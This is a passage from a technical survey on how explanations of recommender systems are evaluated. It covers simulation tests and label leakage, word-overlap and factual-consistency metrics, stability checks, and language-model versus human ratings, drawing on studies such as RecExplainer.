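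*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two tasks. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, the output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output for a changed input. Readers can often guess a model's output unaided, so the study first measured how well people did without explanations. What counts is the gain over that baseline. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

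normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The result is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it misleads.

In the five-film example, the new comedy stays on the list as long as the history contains at least one of the thrillers C and D. There are 31 ways to remove one or more of the five films. A reader without an explanation will probably assume that the comedy depends on the other 1990s comedies, A and B.

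| Explanation | What the reader assumes | Correct out of 31 | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | one 1990s comedy is enough | 19 | – |
| "you like 1990s comedies" | one 1990s comedy is enough | 19 | 0 |
| "you watched 1970s thrillers" | one thriller is enough | 31 | 1 |
| "you watched 1970s thrillers" | both thrillers are necessary | 15 | −0.33 |

The plausible explanation adds nothing because it repeats what the reader already believed. The faithful one doesn't specify whether one thriller is enough, so it can lead to perfect predictions or make them worse, depending on how the reader interprets it. A bad score can therefore mean that an explanation is incomplete rather than false. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets readers answer that an explanation isn't enough to predict a case, and separately measures how many new cases the explanation covers and how often the resulting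 predictions are right. A careful reader of "1970s thrillers" would decline to predict the output for the 16 histories that contain exactly one thriller.

### RecExplainer's two text tests

Lei and colleagues tested whether RecExplainer's explanations contain information about SASRec. They collected 2,500 explanations from each of three models: the hybrid variant of RecExplainer, ChatGPT, and Vicuna, the language model they had used to build RecExplainer. They used four fifths of the explanations for training and the rest for testing.

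The first test used BERT, a small language model, to predict the score SASRec had given an item for a user. BERT's input included the explanation but not the user's history. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower values are better.

| Source of the explanations | Video Games | Films and TV | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.70 | 2.84 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | 3.48 | 2.84 | 1.03 |
| RecExplainer, hybrid | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 |

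On Video Games, the typical error (the square root of these figures) was 1.13 for RecExplainer's texts and 1.87 for ChatGPT's. So RecExplainer's texts contain information about SASRec's scores that the other texts lack, as expected, since neither ChatGPT nor Vicuna had any information about SASRec. It is harder to tell whether the useful information is in the reasons or elsewhere in the text.

In the second test, a BERT model easily identified which of the three models had written an explanation. This shows that the training changed RecExplainer's writing, but it may have changed only its tone. In one published example, ChatGPT wrote that a game "may or may not align" with the user's preferences, while RecExplainer gave a definite answer. A language model trained to imitate a completely different recommender would probably also be easy to recognise, so we can learn very little about SASRec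 from this test.

### How much the verdict gives away

All five RecExplainer explanations that Lei and colleagues print start with "Yes" or "No", because the model is prompted to give its verdict before its reasons. BERT may therefore need only the first word to predict the recommender's output. This problem, in which an explanation passes the test by revealing the output rather than explaining it, is called *label leakage*. Lei and colleagues report no control that gives BERT only the verdict or only the reasons.

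An explanation can make a recommender's scores much easier to predict without giving any reasons for them. Suppose half of SASRec's scores cluster around +2 and half around −2, with a variance of 1 inside each cluster. Without any information, the best prediction is 0, and the mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A reader who gets only a correct "Yes" or "No" can predict +2 or −2, which cuts the error by 80%, to 1.

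The real scores may well form two clusters, since Lei and colleagues left items with middling scores out of the yes-or-no task. If they used the same kind of pairs here, we can estimate what the verdict alone would achieve. RecExplainer's verdicts are sometimes wrong, so let p be the share that are right, and assume that mistakes are equally common in both clusters. With the invented scores, the error becomes

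5 − 4 × (2p − 1)²

| Dataset | Correct verdicts | Fall in error from the verdict alone (invented scores) | Actual fall in error, compared with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Games | 92% | 56% | 65% |
| Films and TV | 81% | 31% | 32% |
| Steam | 98% | 74% | 66% |

The figures are surprisingly close given that the clusters are made up. This is an inference from the published design, not a result that Lei and colleagues report. The true spread of the scores could be quite different, and the reasons may also have helped. But the verdict could plausibly account for most of the improvement, which is smallest on the films, where the verdicts are least accurate. Training BERT on the verdicts alone would be an easy way to test this.

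### Controlling for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed measuring leakage by hiding the input from the simulator and checking whether it could predict the output from the explanation alone. If it could, they counted the explanation as leaking. RecExplainer's score predictor has almost the same set-up, so accurate prediction, which Lei and colleagues treat as a point in their system's favour, would suggest leakage by this measure.

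Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. Explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Good reasons often make the conclusion obvious. The aim is to stop leakage from dominating the score, so they compute the gain over a simulator that sees only the input, separately for the two groups, and take the plain average:

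LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

The adjustment can turn a good result into a bad one. With one system's explanations, the simulator predicted 94% of that system's outputs on the sentence task, but the LAS was −15.8 percentage points. The explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) objects that LAS works less well when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% of them leak, the other 3% still make up half of the score, so a few odd cases can decide it. LAS would probably have this problem with RecExplainer's explanations, because they begin with the verdict.

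Another solution is to show the simulator only explanations of other cases, which can't give away the answer to the case it has to predict. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this, so the simulator has to draw general conclusions about the model from the explanations.

### Simulators that do well without explanations

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used the same safeguard to compare explanations of text classifiers, models that sort texts into classes such as "surgeon" and "dentist". A language model acts as the simulator. It first receives a description of the task and sometimes a general explanation of the classifier. It then receives example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations of those outputs. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations, and its score is the share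 it predicts correctly.

Explanations made no measurable difference when the prompt included the real class names, apparently because the simulator could infer from the biography alone that a person was a surgeon and predict that the classifier had done the same. Explanations clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues re-examined the method with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and the class names. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its answers. The same texts seem to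 be difficult for both language models and classifiers.

Explanations did little to improve the simulators' scores. For three of the four simulators, explanations based on concepts inside the classifier raised the score by about one to three percentage points, and written rationales did not reliably raise it. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations than without. The quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For a group of medical professions, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods got the same average score, 0.712.

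Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally made the scores worse. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators mostly gave the true sentiment, so they agreed with the classifier only about half the time.

Hiding the class names caused another problem. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method that "explains" each class only by naming it, which gives no information about how the classifier works. The method was useless when the names were visible, as it should be, but when they were hidden it scored 2 points higher than the best real method and 14 points higher than no explanation, because the simulator could learn from it that Class_0 meant "surgeon". Replacing the names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since a synonym would work just as well.

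The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Today's best models might use explanations better, but they might also guess more accurately when given none. Explanations improved predictions most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators were less accurate without them.

### People and language models as readers

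Changing the input makes guessing harder and tests whether the reader understands what the output depends on. Hong and Roth (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Readers saw a question and a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, such as one with "some" in place of "all". They made a prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it.

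The accuracy of the 28 human participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% on 700 questions about GPT-4, a gain of about 15 correct answers that could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction. One participant read a persuasive explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, although the explanation didn't determine the answer to that new question.

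Language-model judges gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Hong and Roth also report how often the judges made a prediction, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. The judges' predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A large gain for a language-model judge is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a person.

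People's accuracy also depended more on how the question was changed than on whether they saw an explanation. Before seeing explanations, their accuracy ranged from 36% on one type of changed question to 82% on another. Explanations changed accuracy on any one type by at most six percentage points.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has more encouraging results. It covers 18 language models that answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted their answers to changed cases, which were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions by a normalized gain of 11% to 37%, depending on the model that gave them. Between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures to justify letting a car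 drive on into four men, but it chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario changed places.

The study then replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But by the GPT-5 figures, a different model that gave the same answer could supply around nine tenths of the gain. An explanation can evidently help a reader a great deal even if its writer has no access to the model being explained. This matters for recommenders because a language model that explains SASRec is always a separate model.

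The gains may also depend on the kind of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. After training, the models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and many were wrong.

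### A sound test for recommenders

These studies tested explanations of classifiers and of language models' own answers, so their numbers don't apply to recommenders. Both shortcuts probably still work, because a verdict in the explanation reveals a recommender's output just as it reveals a classifier's, and a reader who sees a history full of racing games can guess that another racing game will score well. Guessing may be less effective here, though, since SASRec isn't given genres, and GPT-4, which had no training on SASRec, did only modestly better than chance on the yes-or-no questions. Explanations would then have more room to improve a reader's predictions than they have with film reviews.

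*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase protocol that one could adapt. The same predictor P forecasts the output for a changed input x′, first from the original input x and output y, and then with the explanation e as well:

without: P(x, y, x′)  with: P(x, y, e, x′)

For a recommender, x is a user's history together with an item, y is whether the item made the list, and x′ has the same item and a new history. Since both phases include y, repeating it in the explanation gives no advantage. It is still best to remove the verdict from the text, and deleting the first word is not enough. One RecExplainer explanation opens with "No" and later repeats the verdict by stating that the game "does not align with the user's gaming preferences".

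A good test would compare four conditions.

| What the reader gets, besides the old and new histories | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| nothing | how far common sense goes |
| the recommender's original verdict | what the verdict gives away |
| the verdict and an outsider's explanation | what any sensible explanation adds |
| the verdict and the explainer's text, with its own verdict removed | what this explainer adds |

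As a control, an ordinary language model would write explanations from the user's history, the item and SASRec's verdict, with no other information from the recommender. RecExplainer's explanations would have to lead to better predictions of SASRec's outputs than either the control explanations or the verdict alone. If they do better than only the verdict, training RecExplainer on SASRec has not made its explanations more informative about SASRec.

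The new histories should differ from the old one by only a few items. Real histories would be ideal, but two people's viewing logs rarely differ by just one or two films, so a researcher would usually have to delete or swap films and accept some unnatural cases. About half of the changes should alter the recommendation. Otherwise a reader can do well by always predicting that the recommendation will stay the same, which would be right for 23 of the 31 altered histories in the five-film example.

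A frozen SASRec returns the same score every time, so a perfect explanation could in principle reach a normalized gain of 100%. A language model may answer the same question differently on another run, which limits how well anyone can predict it. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of only 78%. SASRec also takes little compute to run, which helps because the test needs many cases. With 500 cases, the margin of error on an accuracy of 65% is about four percentage points, more than the gain that Poché and colleagues found for most explanations.

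The test needs extra cases in which the recommender departs from common sense. To find them, one can ask several language models to predict the recommender's output without an explanation, and keep the cases that most of them get wrong. In the five-film example, these are the 12 histories that contain a 1990s comedy but no thriller, or a thriller but no 1990s comedy. A reader who knows that one thriller is enough predicts all 12 correctly, while a reader who thinks the 1990s comedies determine the recommendation gets them all wrong. Both readers make the same predictions for the other 19 histories. But a test with only unusual cases would reward an explainer that always contradicted common sense, so the test must also include ordinary cases, with a separate score for each group.

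## Checking the text against reviews and item facts

Comparing an explanation with an existing text is much easier than rerunning a recommender on thousands of altered histories, which takes access to the model and some computing time. For years, most researchers have used the review that the same user wrote about the same item.

### How reviews became the answer key

A model needs examples to learn to write explanations, but nobody has a record of a recommender's reasons. Reviews are plentiful, and each one links a user, an item and a rating to comments on what the user liked. Researchers therefore trained models to generate the review a user would write, treated the generated review as an explanation, and scored it by its similarity to the real one.

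*Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) traces this practice from small recurrent networks to pretrained language models. Newer systems such as XRec first turn each review into an explanatory paragraph. This removes irrelevant remarks, but explanations are still judged against the customer's opinion. Sani and colleagues list the measures used to evaluate 20 earlier systems, 19 of which used BLEU or ROUGE, which count shared words. *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* still used both in February 2026.

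### Matching words

BLEU takes every run of n consecutive words in the generated text and computes the share P_n that also occurs in the reference. It usually combines runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE measures the share of the reference's words or word sequences that appear in the generated text.

*On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) gives an example of what such counts miss. The real review is "I love this hotel because it has great service", and the generated version has "cookies" in place of "service". Eight of the nine words match, as do seven of the eight two-word sequences, six of the seven three-word sequences and five of the six four-word sequences. The BLEU score is therefore (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = 0.86, although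 the reason given is completely different.

Good paraphrases can score low on BLEU and ROUGE. Sani and colleagues compare a sentence about a rooftop bar's view at sunset with one about watching the sun go down from the top-floor lounge. The pair scores 0.00 on BLEU and 0.08 on a version of ROUGE.

BERTScore is meant to recognise paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a language model to turn each token into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. They match each token with the most similar one in the other text. For a reference with m tokens x_i and a generated text with n tokens y_j,

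Precision = (1/n) × Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

Recall = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The measure handles synonyms better, but Sani and colleagues got 0.94 for a scrambled sentence in which the beautiful rooms and spacious city view "love I".

Raw BERTScores are also easy to misread, because they fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and proposed rescaling each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). In an example on the software's PyPI page, rescaling turns 0.959 into 0.759, which implies that random pairs of English sentences score about 0.83 on average with that model.

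### What a review can and cannot explain

Xie and colleagues ran an early test of whether review-writing models explain anything. They used another model to reverse the sentiment of four- and five-star reviews, then checked whether each of four systems assigned a higher probability to the original than to the reversed version. The systems did so in 15% to 70% of cases, depending on the system and dataset, and most results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. According to an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, only 1% to 8% of the generated reviews implied the real one.

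The sentiment test shows that the generated text was only loosely related to the rating. The test can't identify what produced the rating, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its wording is.

Sani and colleagues object that a review gives a user's opinion, while an explanation should give the system's reasons. For example, a hotel guest who praises the pool is describing a stay that came after the recommendation. If the recommender had only booking records, the pool can't have affected the ranking, so a model that correctly predicts the guest's praise doesn't explain it.

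However, Sani and colleagues partly rely on reviews to test their own system, FIRE. They extract the user's need and the item's feature from the real review and check whether the explanation contains the same ones. On Amazon films, FIRE matched the need in 57% of cases and the feature in 50%, compared with 48% and 36% for PRAG, a system that retrieves past reviews. On Yelp, PRAG did as well as FIRE on needs and slightly better on features. Like the review test of DRE, this test measures how well each system anticipates the review, though Sani and colleagues present the results as evidence of faithfulness.

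One alternative is to ask users directly for their reasons, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did to build the dataset in *REASONER*. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* uses this dataset to test what it calls user-side faithfulness. These reasons are better evidence than reviews of what people want, but users filling in a form have no more access to the recommender's calculation than users writing a review.

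### Checking one statement at a time

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that explanations can persuade people without being factual, so factual errors matter even if reviews can't reveal why the recommender chose an item. An overlap score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which claims are wrong. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) therefore splits the texts into single statements.

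The paper uses reviews from five Amazon categories, with ten topics chosen for each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, lists each opinion in a review with its topic and sentiment. In the paper's example, a six-sentence review of a sweater yields three statements: the design is cute, the material feels cheap, and the sweater runs true to size. The model leaves out that the sweater was a gift. Simple rules then join the statements into a reference explanation.

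If e contains m statements s_l, and a generated explanation e′ contains n statements s′_k, the scores are

Precision = (1/n) × Σ_k f(s′_k, e)

Recall = (1/m) × Σ_l f(s_l, e′)

Here f is a score from another small Llama model for whether the text supports the statement. Precision falls when the explanation makes unsupported claims, and recall falls when it omits statements from the review.

A second version uses an entailment model to compare each generated statement with every statement in the reference, and takes the highest probability of entailment, E. A third version, the "coherence" score, takes the highest value of E − C, where C is the probability of contradiction.

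Suppose a system writes that the sweater has a cute design, runs true to size, feels luxurious and is good value. The probabilities below are invented.

| Generated statement | Does the review support it? | Highest E | Highest E − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cute design | yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| true to size | yes (1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| feels luxurious | no (0) | 0.03 | 0 |
| good value | no (0) | 0.05 | 0 |
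| Average (precision) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

Recall is 2/3, because the explanation covers the design and the size but not the cheap material.

"Feels luxurious" contradicts "feels cheap", yet it lowers the score no more than "good value", which the review doesn't mention. E − C might be −0.96 against "feels cheap", but the formula keeps only the highest value, and "feels luxurious" neither implies nor contradicts "cute design". A statement can score below zero only if E − C is negative against every statement in the reference. Even so, XRec's average was negative in four of the five categories. Kabongo and Guigue take negative values as a sign that explanations contradict the reviews. That may be right, especially for reviews with a single statement, but the entailment model may also be wrongly classifying unrelated statements as contradictions.

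### Six systems with low scores

Kabongo and Guigue tested six systems. NRT and Att2Seq are recurrent networks, PETER and CER are small Transformers, PEPLER uses GPT-2, and XRec uses Llama 2. All are much weaker than current language models. The table gives the range over the five categories.

| System | Precision, language model | Recall, language model | Precision, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
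| NRT | 4–21% | 0.3–10% | 5–25% |
| Att2Seq | 23–28% | 19–24% | 9–18% |
| CER | 19–26% | 12–17% | 8–21% |
| PETER | 18–24% | 12–15% | 8–22% |
| PEPLER | 16–26% | 12–21% | 7–24% |
| XRec | 23–33% | 19–30% | 5–14% |

The language model's precision scores ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%, while BERTScores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Kabongo and Guigue call this a dramatic gap between similarity and factual accuracy. Part of the gap probably comes from BERTScore's scale. If they used the standard English model without rescaling, the BERTScores are mediocre too, because 0.81 is slightly below the typical score for a random pair of sentences and 0.90 becomes about 0.41 after rescaling.

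The two kinds of precision also rank the systems very differently. In four of the five categories, XRec has the highest precision according to the language model and the lowest according to the entailment model. Both methods give every system low scores, but they don't help much in choosing between them.

### Is a true statement an error if the review omits it?

If the sweater explanation is checked against a single customer's review that doesn't mention price, "good value" counts against it, even if fifty other customers praised the price. This could happen often. *Rank, Don't Generate* reports that, for Amazon sports products, one review contains 4.6 statements on average, while all the reviews of one product together contain about 65 different ones.

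Kabongo and colleagues also tested a system that picks five statements at random from those that customers made about the right product. Only 7% to 9% of them, depending on the category, matched the target customer's review. Picking the statements that this customer makes most often about other products raised the share to between 10% and 18%. Precision can therefore be very low even when no claim is invented. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 study, because the matching rules are stricter here.

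If the goal is to predict what this customer will mention, a statement missing from the customer's review can fairly count as an error, but its absence doesn't make it a hallucination. Kabongo and Guigue treat it as one when they attribute low precision to frequent hallucination. A better check would separate claims that the evidence contradicts, claims that other reviews or the catalogue support, and claims with no support anywhere. Recall has a related problem because it penalises the explanation for omitting that the sweater feels cheap, which is hardly a reason to recommend it.

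### True statements that don't suit the user

*Beyond Factual Correctness* checks explanations against an item's attributes and, separately, against the user's tastes. In its example, a user who likes warm, funny films gets a recommendation for a prison drama about hope and redemption. The explanation praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering. The film does depict suffering realistically, but the user usually avoids that.

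The study extracts the features that each explanation mentions and computes two error rates:

Fact-based error = features the item doesn't have / features mentioned

Preference-based error = features that don't fit the user / features mentioned

It averages both over all explanations. A feature fits the user if the user's past reviews praised it, or if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 with the average embedding of the features the user praised. The second condition allows for new interests. The table compares three systems, all using Llama-3.1-8B. G-Refer retrieves evidence from a graph, and PURE, the study's own system, selects facts that fit the user before the language model writes anything.

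| System | Books: fact / preference | Films and TV: fact / preference | Yelp: fact / preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMXRec | 0.386 / 0.514 | 0.315 / 0.455 | 0.489 / 0.512 |
| G-Refer | 0.112 / 0.455 | 0.095 / 0.315 | 0.186 / 0.552 |
| PURE | 0.098 / 0.168 | 0.082 / 0.145 | 0.073 / 0.121 |

For books, only 11% of the features in G-Refer's explanations were false, but 46% didn't fit the user, so a fact check would miss most of the features that didn't fit. PURE's lead on preferences is less surprising, because PURE selects evidence by similarity to the user's history and the measure also rewards that similarity.

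Fifteen graduate students then compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 pairs of users and items, with three students judging each pair. Their majority choice agreed with the preference-based error in 75% to 84% of cases, or 93% when ties were excluded. The measure therefore captures something people recognise. But the comparison covers only two systems with very different scores, so it doesn't show whether the measure can detect smaller differences.

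An explanation with a low preference-based error can also hide the real reason for a recommendation. If the recommender promoted the prison drama because it is bleak, an explanation that mentions only hope and redemption would leave that reason out.

### Should an explanation stay the same when the history changes?

In RobustExplain, Zhang and Friedman tested the stability of explanations with an artificial shop of 200 products. For each of 20 users, a language model explained a recommendation from the user's original history and again from altered versions of it. The alterations added random clicks, shuffled the order, added purchases from unfamiliar categories, replaced purchases to imitate changing tastes, or deleted details such as ratings. Each type of alteration had five levels of severity, which gave 500 pairs of explanations per model.

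The stability score is a weighted average of four similarities between the two explanations: word counts, keywords, BLEU score and length. It averaged 0.509 across the four models, ranging from 0.492 for the two smallest to 0.532 for the largest.

The severity of the noise barely changed the average score. It was 0.533 at the mildest level, where the random-click test adds one item, and 0.524 at the most severe, where the test increases the number of items by about half. If noise were the main reason the explanations differed, more noise should have made them differ more. Much of the difference probably comes from the language model's choice of words, which can vary between runs. Zhang and Friedman report no control in which a model explains the same history twice. Such a control would show how much of the gap between 0.5 and 1 is due to noise.

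The test also keeps the recommended item fixed and never reruns a recommender, so it can't show whether an explanation should have changed. In the five-film example, suppose an accidental click adds a documentary to the history, and this raises the new comedy's score by 0.60, more than it should. The documentary is now the largest single influence, ahead of thriller C at 0.40. A faithful explanation has to mention it, however odd that looks. An explanation that stays the same would get a better stability score but hide the recommender's instability from the developer.

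An explanation should stay stable when the recommender's reasons stay the same. To test this, a researcher would run the recommender on both histories, measure each film's influence by deleting it, and compare the change in the explanation with the change in those influences.

### An unfaithful explanation with perfect scores

Some researchers call explanations "faithful" if they fit the item and the user's history. In *The Oracle and The Prism* (Zhang, 2025), the explainer receives the history and the recommended item but nothing else from the recommender. It learned from a larger language model that was prompted to write a "personalized, and persuasive explanation". Human raters judged its explanations more faithful than the larger model's, but they can't have been judging whether it gave the recommender's reasons.

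In the original five-film example, the explanation "this is a 1990s comedy and you have watched two" is true but unfaithful, because the comedies added little to the score. The faithful explanation is "you watched two 1970s thrillers". Suppose the user has praised both kinds of film before, and later reviews the new one as a fun 1990s comedy, like two others they had seen.

| Check | "This is a 1990s comedy and you have watched two" | "You watched two 1970s thrillers" |
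|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the review | high | low |
| Statement precision | 100% | 0% |
| Fact-based error | 0 | 1, if the check treats "1970s thriller" as a feature of the new film |
| Preference-based error | 0 | 0 |
| Same explanation after an irrelevant click | yes | yes |

The unfaithful explanation passes every check, while the faithful one fails up to three. Training an explainer on these scores would teach it to write about the comedies.

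## Ratings by language models and by people

Raters need only the explanation and some instructions, not reviews or facts to compare it with. They can judge qualities that are hard to count, such as whether a reason is clear or convincing. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language-model judge, which grades the explanation on a written scale.

### RecExplainer's scale from 0 to 3

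Lei and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the explanations of RecExplainer's three variants and of two untrained models. Each prompt contained the user's purchase history, the item in question, SASRec's verdict on it ("yes" or "no"), the explanation, and this scale:

| Grade | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wrong | not considered |
| 1 | right | missing, irrelevant or partly invented |
| 2 | right | consistent with the history and the item, but with minor flaws, such as a lack of persuasiveness |
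| 3 | right | a summary of the user's habits and a thorough analysis of how well the item fits them |

The prompt also told GPT-4 to ignore the length of the text. These are the average grades over 500 cases per dataset:

| Model | Video Games | Films and TV | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecExplainer, hybrid | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.49 |
| RecExplainer, behaviour | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.47 |
| Vicuna | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
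| ChatGPT | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| RecExplainer, intention | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

The hybrid variant's lead over the behaviour variant is clear on Video Games, but on Steam it is well within the sampling error for 500 cases.

The only information from SASRec in the judge's prompt is its verdict, so GPT-4 can check whether an explainer predicted that verdict but not which purchases led to it. The rest of the scale measures whether the text fits the history and whether it is persuasive. In the five-film example, "yes, because you like 1990s comedies" could get a 3 with a little elaboration, while the faithful answer, "yes, because you watched 1970s thrillers", might get a 1 for irrelevance.

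### How far the raters agreed

Three master's students who specialised in recommender systems used the same scale to grade 600 texts, written by five models for 120 of the Video Games cases. The students didn't know which model had written each text. Their average grades followed the same trend as GPT-4's.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same grade, beyond what chance would produce:

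κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. Suppose each rater gives a 3 to 60% of the texts, a 2 to 30% and a 1 to 10%. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the texts. If they actually agree on 66%, kappa is 0.20 / 0.54 = 0.37.

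The average kappa was 0.37 between two students and 0.32 between GPT-4 and a student. Lei and colleagues call both values moderate, but the usual label for 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", according to *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026).

Kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between 3 and 2 as to one between 3 and 0. Spearman's rank correlation compares only how two raters order the texts. It was 0.56 between students and 0.71 between GPT-4 and a student. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree on every grade and still have a rank correlation of 1, so GPT-4 may have ordered the texts much as the students did while using the grades differently.

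Some of this agreement should result from the scoring rule alone, because everyone had SASRec's verdict and a text with the wrong verdict gets a 0. Suppose a fifth of the texts had the wrong verdict, as the models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions roughly suggests, and the students gave all of those a 0. With an overall kappa of 0.37, kappa for the other texts would then be at most about 0.1, whatever the mix of 1s, 2s and 3s. Either the students barely agreed about the quality of the reasons, or they didn't always apply the rule. Kappa for the texts with correct verdicts would show which, but Lei and colleagues don't report it.

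### The best imitator with the worst grades

The intention variant was the best at predicting SASRec's yes-or-no outputs, but its explanations got the lowest grades because they cited purchases that the customers had never made. GPT-4 could check each explanation against the real history, and an explanation with invented details can score at most 1. On Steam, the variant's predictions were right 99% of the time, but its explanations averaged 1.34. If its predictions were equally accurate in the graded texts, GPT-4 must have given at least about two thirds of those texts a 1 or a 0.

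The grades therefore revealed a serious factual error that measuring agreement with the recommender can't detect. But they would not have revealed a problem with an explanation that cited real purchases that had no influence on SASRec.

Lei and colleagues also left out the training tasks one at a time and used GPT-4's grades to measure what each contributed. The yes-or-no questions and the reconstruction of the user's history mattered most. This is hardly surprising given the grading scale, since the yes-or-no questions teach the model to get the verdict right, and reconstructing the history should help it avoid inventing purchases.

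### A grade the scale should rule out

Vicuna's average of 2.07 on Video Games is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. A wrong verdict has to score 0 and the highest score is 3, so an average of 2.07 requires the right verdict in at least 2.07 / 3 = 69% of cases. In the separate accuracy test, Vicuna was right 50.3% of the time.

The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap. In the accuracy test, the model answers only yes or no for each of two items, one that SASRec scores highly and one that it scores low. A model that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and Vicuna's results on the three datasets (50.3%, 50.1% and 50.0%) are close to that. The prompt for explanations also includes a request for a summary of the user's habits, which may have produced more varied and accurate verdicts.

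The cases may differ too. Lei and colleagues don't state how many of the 500 graded items SASRec would have recommended. If it would have recommended 70% of them, a model that always answered "yes" would have been right 70% of the time.

Or GPT-4 may not have followed the rule. In the published example about *Far Cry 2*, the printed part of Vicuna's answer describes the match between user and game as "moderate" without giving a definite verdict. A judge can't easily mark that as wrong, and Lei and colleagues write that ambiguous answers of this kind tended to fall under grade 2. GPT-4 may even have favored Vicuna's answer where it conflicted with SASRec's output. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges of question answering tended to rely on what they had learned in training when researchers gave them a swapped reference answer. The problem almost disappeared when the new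 reference matched that knowledge. In a test of recommender explanations, this tendency would do the most harm where the recommender departs from common sense, and those are the cases a developer most needs to understand.

Most of this would be easy to settle by having a program compare the verdicts with SASRec's and having the judge grade only the reasons.

### Can a judge stand in for the user?

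The students were grading explanations meant for other people. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early test of language models as judges, used the recipients' own ratings as the standard. Thirty-nine people each received eight film recommendations, with about eight explanations per film. They rated about 2,500 explanations in all, from 1 to 5, for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and fit with their interests. The table shows how closely other raters' scores correlated with the recipients' scores, averaged over these four criteria.

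| Rater | All ratings together | Explanations of one film for one user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Two outside annotators, averaged | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE (shared words) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BLEU (runs of up to four words) | −0.02 | 0.11 |

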